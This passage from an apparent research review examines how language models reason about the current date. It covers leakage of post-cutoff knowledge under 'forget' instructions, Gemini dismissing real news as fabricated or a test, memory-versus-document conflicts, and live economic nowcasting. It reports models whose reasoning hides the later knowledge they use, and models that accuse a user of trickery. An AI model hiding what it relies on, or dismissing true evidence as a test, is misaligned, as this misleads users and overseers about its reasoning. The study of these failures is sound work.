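| May 2021: rate 0.0%, growth 0.4%, inflation 4.2% | Growth | Kimi-K2 | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| | | Qwen3 | 2.1% | 0.1% |

When the stated date was 2008, the models mostly took the figures to mean that a recession was beginning, and they forecast lower inflation and growth as well as lower rates. When it was 2030, they saw an inflation problem that required higher rates. They interpreted the 2021 figures as a recovery from the pandemic under one date and as stagnation under the other.

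Stating the date seems to prompt a model to draw on its training data about that period. Kimi-K2 cited the 40% fall in share prices since 2007, although its instructions ruled out any information from after November 2005. DeepSeek-V3.1 often forecast a rate of zero without mentioning anything its instructions ruled out.

Some of this is background knowledge that forecasters had at the time. Anyone forecasting in November 2008, for example, knew that banks were failing. Eliseev and Seleznev therefore ran a second version that allowed knowledge up to the forecast date. The forecasts still differed, but this version cannot separate the effect of background knowledge from that of knowledge of the future. At least one forecast explicitly used later events. Given a date in August 2008, Qwen3 based its inflation forecast on the sharp fall in oil prices "in late 2008 and early 2009".

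A model in everyday use is closer to the 2030 condition, since it has a few current figures and a date later than its training text. In that condition, the models relied on general rules, such as the rule that a central bank raises rates when inflation is above target. Forecasts of 2.5% to 3% could come from such a rule or from anchoring on the rates that were usual before 2005, the last year the prompt allowed the models to draw on. Both would raise the forecast from 1%, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models used the figures sensibly or anchored.

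### Asking a model to forget

Other researchers have tested directly whether an instruction can take a model back in time. Gao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025), told three models to act as if their knowledge ended at an earlier date, then asked three kinds of question. The results fell steeply as the link to the forbidden knowledge became less direct:

| Kind of question | Example | Average success |
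|---|---|---|
| Facts | Who is the US president, as of 2022? | 82.5% |
| Word meanings | What does "TikTok" mean, as of about 2010? | 70.0% |
| Consequences of later events | When will the Tokyo Olympics take place, as of 2018? | 19.2% |

The right answer to the last question is 2020, because nobody in 2018 knew that a pandemic would delay the Games. The models could avoid naming a later president, but they usually still gave 2021, the year to which the pandemic delayed the Games. The 70% success rate for word meanings is less impressive than it sounds, because even a tiny shift towards the older meaning counted as a success.

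The low figure for consequences also depends on the model and the set-up. With the same kind of instruction, DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, succeeded in 70% to 72% of cases. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) reused a filtered set of these questions in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*. GPT-4o chose the right answer 50% of the time with a plain instruction, 25% when also told to think step by step, and 66% when it first restated its cutoff and recalled a relevant dated fact. The researchers suggest that open-ended reasoning brings up later events, while restating the cutoff keeps the model focused on the limit.

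In a separate test, Asai and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 whether wars, battles and other events that it could date correctly had ever happened. When the prompt set a knowledge cutoff no later than the year of the event, the right answer was no. The model answered no 72% of the time with the plain instruction and 90% with the best prompt.

### Pretended and real ignorance in forecasting

Getting a model to change its answer is easier than getting it to forecast as badly as someone who doesn't know the outcome. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the harder task in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, using nine models and 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Of these questions, 201 were resolved before all nine models' training cutoffs and 276 after all of them. The prompt told the models to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023.

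They measured forecasts by the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Here y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Without the instruction, the models averaged about 0.11 on questions whose outcomes they could have read and 0.24 on later ones. If the instruction had made the models truly ignorant of the outcomes, and the questions were equally hard, the two scores would have become equal. The instruction closed 48% of the gap. The headline figure of 52% is the share of the gap that remained, not an improvement in the forecasts.

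Harder questions in the later group probably explain little of this, because human forecasters found the groups about equally difficult, scoring 0.232 and 0.243. Li and colleagues also compared two models on questions settled in the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training text covered most or all of that quarter, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, with a cutoff in September 2024, scored 0.204. The two models did about equally well on questions neither could have seen.

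The 52% is probably still too high as a measure of leaked knowledge. The earlier questions were at most about 15 months after January 2023, while the later ones were at least two years after it. A forecaster who knew nothing past that date would do worse on the later questions. The human scores don't correct for this, because people made those forecasts within two weeks of each question opening. The comparison between DeepSeek and GPT-5.1 avoids the problem, but it includes only two models.

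The gap remained when the models were asked to reason step by step under the instruction, but their explanations did not reveal the leak: about 98% made no reference to anything after the cutoff. The gap was larger in the three reasoning models (0.097) than in the other six (0.067).

DeepSeek-R1 was one of the three models, although it did well in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*. That test counted a success whenever the model switched to another option, and a capable model can infer which option the instruction calls for. Giving a suitably uncertain probability is much harder, because the model would have to estimate what it would have forecast without the memory.

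### Writing as if it were 1913

Stating a date changes a model's writing style less easily than it changes the facts the model gives. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, told GPT-4o that a passage came from a book published in 1913 and asked it to continue in the same style. They had another model estimate when each continuation was written. Most of GPT-4o's continuations looked like 21st-century prose, and giving it twenty examples instead of one did not help. A far smaller model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914 matched the period closely.

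Fine-tuning worked better than prompting. Text from a version of GPT-4o mini trained on about 2,000 passages from the period also passed as period writing when tested with the dating model, but human readers were more likely to detect it. In one test, experts tried to identify which of four answers came from a real period source. The questions were ones whose answers have changed since 1914, such as the cause of the disease beriberi. Experts picked the real answer 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time and unmodified GPT-4o's answer 10% of the time.

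Some prompted answers included remarks that a fact was not yet known in 1914. The model had taken the date into account but was commenting on it instead of writing like someone living then. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer models have improved, but that none yet represents the years from 1831 to 1930 fully persuasively. Commercial models even did better at free writing than models trained only on historical text.

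### Why moving forward is a different task

All these tests set the date before the end of the model's training data, so the model has to ignore what it knows about later events. Today's date falls after the training data ends, so a model told that date has nothing to ignore and should instead become less certain by the right amount.

Suppose a country changes its head of government once every four years on average, with the same chance of a change in every month. The probability that the leader at a model's cutoff is still in office m months later is

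P(same leader) = e^(−m/48)

This gives 83% after 9 months, 65% after 21 months and 50% after 33 months. A model can work out from a stated date which of these figures to use, but not who the new leader is.

The leakage rates measure how often a model uses knowledge of later events despite an instruction to ignore it. They therefore don't apply to events after the model's training text, which it has no knowledge of. The rates also don't show that a model defaults to the conditions of older years, because the model that kept the delayed date of the Olympics was relying on its newest information.

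The weakness on indirect consequences may carry over. A model that can name the president of 2022 but still moves the Olympics has applied the date to the direct question but not to everything that depends on the date. Similarly, a model told that it is December 2026 might give the right year and still treat two-year-old prices as current. Van Adrichem and colleagues found a similar split between the year some models gave and the verb tenses they used. But this is an argument by analogy, and none of the experiments on forgetting tests it.

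The little direct evidence on moving the stated date forward is mildly encouraging. Dhingra and colleagues wrote 86 questions about the future location of things, including some that move every year, such as the NBA All-Star Game, and some that never move, such as the Space Needle in Seattle. They measured how widely each model spread its probability over possible cities or countries as the stated year advanced. The model trained on dated text up to 2018 lost certainty fastest about things that move often. Its uncertainty about the others stayed almost flat until 2022, then began to rise, even for landmarks.

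The model trained on the same news without dates also put the three groups of questions in the right order, so training with dates isn't essential for that ordering. The model trained with dates scored higher on facts from 2019 and 2020 (22.2 against 19.8), but only because it retained facts that were still true.

Eliseev and Seleznev provide the only comparable evidence from large recent models. To check their method, they set the cutoff in the prompt to August 2025, close to the models' release, and moved the stated date forward in steps to late 2035 without changing the economic figures. The forecasts usually changed much less than they had between a true past date and 2030. Exceptions included Qwen3's growth forecasts, which varied with the month of the year. Moving a date that is already beyond the training text therefore seems to matter little if the prompt also supplies current figures.

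That stability is reasonable for a central forecast, because the same figures can support the same expectation in 2027 and 2035. But each answer was a single number, and the spread of a hundred such numbers does not measure the uncertainty the model would state if asked. A better test would give a model no news and ask for an 80% range for something such as a share index at different dates after its cutoff. If the index moves randomly, the range should widen with the square root of the time elapsed, making it about 1.9 times as wide after 33 months as after 9.

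## Whether retrieved news overrides the training years

A model given the current date can estimate how much time has passed since its training, but not what happened in the meantime. A search tool can supply the missing news, but this corrects the model's beliefs about the present only if the model accepts the results. Some models have treated real news as invented.

### Genuine news taken for fiction

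On November 17, 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told the model that the year was 2025. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reports that the model insisted it was 2024 and accused him of trying to trick it. When Karpathy showed it news articles, images and screenshots of Google results, it called them fabricated and listed supposed signs of AI manipulation. He had forgotten to turn on its search tool. Once he turned it on, the model checked the headlines, accepted the date and apologized.

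The source of the evidence seems to have mattered more than its content. Some doubt was reasonable, since anyone can fake a screenshot, but the model's only evidence that it was still 2024 was that its training text ended that year.

A model can retrieve current news and still treat it as unreal. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026), the blogger Jeff Kaufman describes the visible reasoning of Gemini 3.0 Pro. When he asked who led the US Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning had taken news pages from 2026 for "alternate reality or satire". It also treated GPT-5.2, a real model, as speculative. For a question about the vice president, it concluded that the search results were "almost certainly simulated". Its prompt gave the date as February 12, 2026, which is the usual remedy, but this strengthened the mistake because the model took the date as a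 further sign that someone was testing it.

Kaufman adds that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer anyway, after spending a lot of time and computation on the supposed hypothetical. Other users report errors that affected their work. In *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future*, a post by raoul on Google's developer forum, the model took a 2026 date in a log as evidence of a bug. The problem is older than Gemini 3. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, the model apologized when a user corrected it about the date, then described April 3, 2025 as about a year away.

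### The part played by post-training

In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail* described an experiment on what causes this "date confusion". The researchers used 800 prompts to ask models to summarize documents dated 2026, then had another model check for any doubt in the reasoning or the answer that it was really 2026. Both Gemini 3 Flash and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro showed date confusion.

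They then fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash several times on the same 10,000 prompts, changing only which model had written the example answers. The date confusion persisted when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but largely disappeared when they came from other developers' models.

In 734 of the prompts, an example answer mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for these prompts and other models' answers for the rest was enough to produce the confusion, and swapping the two sources prevented it. Deleting the 734 prompts had almost no effect, perhaps because the remaining Gemini answers contained fainter signs of the same attitude.

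The base model was identical in every run, so its training window cannot by itself explain the doubt. Pretraining probably determines which year Gemini assumes by default, and the post-training examples probably determine whether it disputes evidence of a later year. If so, these cases are poor evidence for the formative-years account, even though they seem to illustrate it most vividly.

The behaviour may not be unique to Gemini. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post reported a quick test in which responses from Google's open Gemma models expressed doubt about the date, but not much more often than responses from Alibaba's Qwen 3.5.

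### From a search query to a judgment

Retrieved news can fail to change a judgment at any of several steps:

1. The model decides whether to search, and may see no need to.
2. It writes a query. A model that takes the year to be 2024 may search for "inflation forecast 2024" and find pages that confirm its mistake.
3. The search tool adds text from the results to the prompt.
4. The model weighs that text against what it already expects, and may judge it mistaken, satirical or part of a test.
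5. It writes an answer, which may follow the results even if its reasoning has called them fictional.

The weighing in step 4 can go wrong in a way that more evidence doesn't fix. Suppose a model gives an event a 1% chance of having happened, and gives a 5% chance to the possibility that someone is testing it with invented pages. If any such test would include this event, the probability that the event is real is about

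0.01 / (0.01 + 0.05) = 17%

More pages don't raise this figure, because a tester could have invented those too. This might be why Karpathy's extra screenshots made no difference.

The mistake is to assume that a tester would have chosen this particular event. If only one invented scenario in a hundred would include it, the probability becomes

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.05 × 0.01) = 95%

Almost any specific event of 2025 looked unlikely in 2024, but so did any specific forgery.

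Step 5 matters for forecasts. A model that treats today's interest rate as part of a fictional scenario can still report it correctly, but it is unknown whether the model would also use that rate when judging something else, such as a mortgage.

### When documents contradict what a model learned

Researchers usually study step 4 by giving a model a passage that contradicts something it learned in training. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes the outcome as a weighted choice between memory and documents, with the weight on memory varying by question. That weight is high for well-known facts and low when the model is unsure. The low weight should help with news, since a model has no firm memory of events after its cutoff. The risk that the model will favor outdated memory is greater for well-known facts that have since changed.

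The quality and amount of evidence also matter. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares earlier experiments. In one, researchers only swapped a name in a single passage, and models kept their memorized answer in 47% of conflicts. In another, the passages were fluent and written to support the new answer, and models followed them 96% of the time. When given 50 to 100 passages, models gave the memorized answer in under 3.6% of cases. A search that returns several coherent articles is more like the last two experiments than the first.

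Recent models can also rely too much on the text they read. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a test in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions about its own knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when it read plausible text that contradicted the right answer. In *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a Qwen model repeated a wrong fact from its documents without any warning in 69.2% of cases, and a Llama model did so in 26.4%.

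The method proposed in *Don't Pick a Winner* gives more weight to the model's own knowledge, which cut those rates to 11.1% and 14.1%. But it did not help on questions about housing statutes, where the models' memory was wrong 60% of the time and the documents were right. The Qwen model did better on these questions when it simply read the documents. When a model reads about the present, its memory is often wrong and the documents right, so training it to resist false documents could make it worse at accepting true news.

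Most of these experiments use false documents, which a model may be right to reject. The German legal questions are a better guide to how models treat true information. On the recent amendments, GPT-5.1 did far better when given the correct text than when using web search, so the main difficulty was probably finding the text.

### Sixteen economic indicators in real time

LiveMacroEval tests the whole process, from query to estimate. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four AI agents with web search estimate sixteen US indicators before their official release, a task economists call nowcasting. The indicators covered production, spending and prices, jobs, and housing. Each agent gave a new estimate every hour from the last week of the month in question until the release. The main test ran for about six months and covered releases from December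 1, 2025 to May 5, 2026. No agent could have learned the answers in training, because nobody had published them yet.

The benchmark for comparison was the median forecast of the professional economists whom Bloomberg surveys. Zhao and colleagues gave more weight to indicators that move the stock market. They first estimated from data since 2010 how much share prices react to a surprise in each indicator, then calculated the reaction that each agent's estimate implied:

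predicted return = β · (estimate − consensus) / σ

Here β is the usual reaction and σ is the typical size of a surprise. The score compares the squared errors of these predictions, E, with those of a forecaster who always expects no surprise:

score = (E of consensus − E of agent) / (E of consensus + E of agent)

Repeating the consensus therefore scores zero, and a positive score means the agent did better than the consensus. The last column in this table gives the share of market moves whose direction the agent's estimates predicted, with larger moves counting more.

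| Agent | Score | Direction right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.004 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.028 | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.029 | 43% |
| Qwen3-80B | −0.122 | 57% |
| Statistical model using past values only | −0.118 | about 50% or more |

GPT-5's result is a statistical tie with the consensus. The next two scores are less impressive than they look, because an agent can score close to zero by staying near the consensus. Both agents did worse than chance on direction.

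The agents did not seem to copy published forecasts. Their final estimates were typically 0.42σ from the consensus, and the gap didn't close as the release approached. They did best on production and housing, while consumer prices, retail sales and the Federal Reserve's preferred price index accounted for 87% of the average agent's shortfall.

A simulated betting test showed the same split. Every hour, Zhao and colleagues bet an imaginary dollar on the range containing each agent's latest estimate, at prices from the betting site Polymarket. For economic growth, bets on three of the four agents' estimates earned more than bets on the Atlanta Fed's. For inflation, bets on the Cleveland Fed's estimate or the Bloomberg consensus earned more than bets on any agent's.

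Zhao and colleagues also let GPT-5 keep estimating three indicators for five days after their release. Each time, its estimates moved to the official figure within a day. This is the clearest evidence here that a published figure found through search replaces the model's earlier one. Similarly, GPT-3.5 readily used price data in its prompt.

Estimating an unpublished figure leaves more room for judgment. GPT-5 attached short explanations to its later estimates, and Zhao and colleagues found 604 that contained both a calculation they could check and a final figure. The final figure differed from the calculated one in 69.5% of these, often because the model had adjusted the result. In one example, it started from economic output of $24,066 billion and annual growth of 1.3%. It wrongly applied the whole year's growth to one quarter, giving $24,379 billion, then made a "modest" cut to $24,050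 billion, which turned the growth into a slight decline.

LiveMacroEval has one large gap as a test of anchoring. The agents never gave estimates without search, so nobody can calculate their prior weights.

### An inflation spike and a frozen unemployment rate

The appendix on shared errors uses two terms that could be mistaken for anchoring to the training window. One, the "anchored-inflation floor", describes the economists' consensus forecast rather than the agents. Because people expect US inflation to stay near its target, economists forecast it accurately. Their consensus missed by at most 0.1 points in four of the five months tested, so the agents had almost no room to do better.

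The other is "stale anchors", where the comparison is closer. Qwen3-235B put US unemployment at 3.9% in both months scored, when the real rate was 4.3% to 4.4%. The rate was last at 3.9% in spring 2024, about a year before the first Qwen3 models came out, so the figure could easily have come from training. If the model would also have answered 3.9% without search, its prior weight on this question was 1. But it might have taken the figure from an old page instead, and Zhao and colleagues did not record what the agents searched for or read. The same model also updated well on inflation.

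The inflation figures for March 2026 are the best test of how the agents handled a sudden change. Energy prices had jumped, with gasoline up 21.2% in a month, and annual inflation reached 3.3%. Core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, was only 2.6%.

| Agent | Median estimate, April 2–7 | Last estimate before release on April 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.50% | 3.30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.65% | 3.42% |
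| Qwen3-235B | 3.10% | 3.20% |
| Qwen3-80B | 2.65% | 2.70% |

GPT-5's exact answer was partly luck. Its estimates were widely scattered and kept returning to 2.4% during April. Zhao and colleagues link the rise in its estimate on April 8 to a report on gasoline stocks and to Federal Reserve minutes that warned of higher inflation. By their calculation, the rise implies that GPT-5 added about 10 points to its estimate of gasoline inflation. But the report showed stocks falling by only 0.19 million barrels more than expected, which seems too small a surprise to explain such a large change. March was also over by then, so drivers had paid the higher prices and the press could report them. It is at least as likely that the estimate rose because a search happened to find a better page.

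Qwen3-80B's inflation figure barely changed. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model was tracking core inflation, although the prompt asked for the figure covering all items. Its training years could also explain the number, since US inflation was 2.6% in October 2024 and 2.7% in November.

The betting data make a fixed figure from training unlikely. In February, when inflation was 2.4%, Qwen3-80B's estimate was in the right range 70% of the time. A model stuck at 2.65% would have been wrong throughout. Core inflation would explain both months only if it too had been close to 2.4% in February. A simpler explanation is that the model started from the last published figure and adjusted too little. Taking 3.3% as what the evidence implied, the weight it gave to February's figure was

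(3.3 − 2.7) / (3.3 − 2.4) = 0.67

That is strong resistance to news, but the old figure was a month old and probably came from search.

All four agents made a similar error when other series changed direction sharply:

| Monthly change | Official figure | Consensus | Range of the four agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durable goods orders, February | −1.4% | −1.2% | −0.50% to +0.89% |
| Industrial production, March | −0.5% | +0.1% | +0.15% to +0.30% |
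| Retail sales, March | +1.7% | +1.4% | +0.40% to +0.60% |

Every estimate was too close to an ordinary month. The retail figures are the most informative, because economists predicted most of the surge. Zhao and colleagues think the agents pulled their estimates towards the recent trend. An expectation learned in training would produce the same pattern, since an ordinary month in 2026 is much like an ordinary month in 2023. These are also the three clearest cases out of many releases, and some errors went the other way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated growth for the last quarter of 2025 at 4.24%, while the consensus was 2.8% and the official figure was 1.4%.

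### When news makes forecasts worse

Giving recent news too much weight is the opposite of anchoring, and it also causes errors. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, tested GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on 150 yes-or-no questions from prediction markets. The questions dated from January to July 2025, after the models' cutoffs. Each model answered once with only the question and the date on which someone had posted it, and once with up to ten news extracts from before that date. This table averages the accuracy of the four models:

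| Subject | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |
| All questions | 64% | 62% |

News made no clear difference overall. GPT-5 was the only model that improved, from 63% to 66%, while the other three lost 2 to 4 points. Each subject had only 25 questions, so chance could explain several of the differences between subjects.

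The probability scores in the study are less reliable than the accuracy figures. GPT-4.1 was right on 88% of the geopolitical questions without news, yet had a Brier score of 0.40. If its stated probabilities had matched its yes-or-no answers, its score could not have been worse than 0.34. The scoring may have treated confidence in "no" as the probability of "yes".

Karkar and Chopra describe three ways in which news misled the models. Without news, one model correctly doubted that the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 on June 13, but after reading about record highs, it predicted that the index would be above that level. Another model switched to wrongly predicting that US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June, because headlines had described this as likely. A third model had correctly interpreted MATS as an academic programme that opens applications in March, but changed its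 interpretation because the search results were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show.

The first two errors are consistent with the models giving too little weight to their prior expectations, since they abandoned a sound one because of a few excited headlines. But these are selected examples, and Karkar and Chopra don't report how common each kind of error was.

LiveMacroEval's agents overreacted too. In a follow-up in July and August 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted surprises averaging 0.97σ, while the actual surprises averaged 0.62σ, and it got the direction right for 38% of releases. Zhao and colleagues then tried a team of agents built on the same model, in which one agent gathered figures, another checked them independently and a third reconciled the two. The team predicted smaller surprises, averaging 0.26σ, and got the direction right 54% of the time. It scored +0.020, against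 −0.080 for the single agent. The comparison covers only one month of releases, so the difference could be due to chance.
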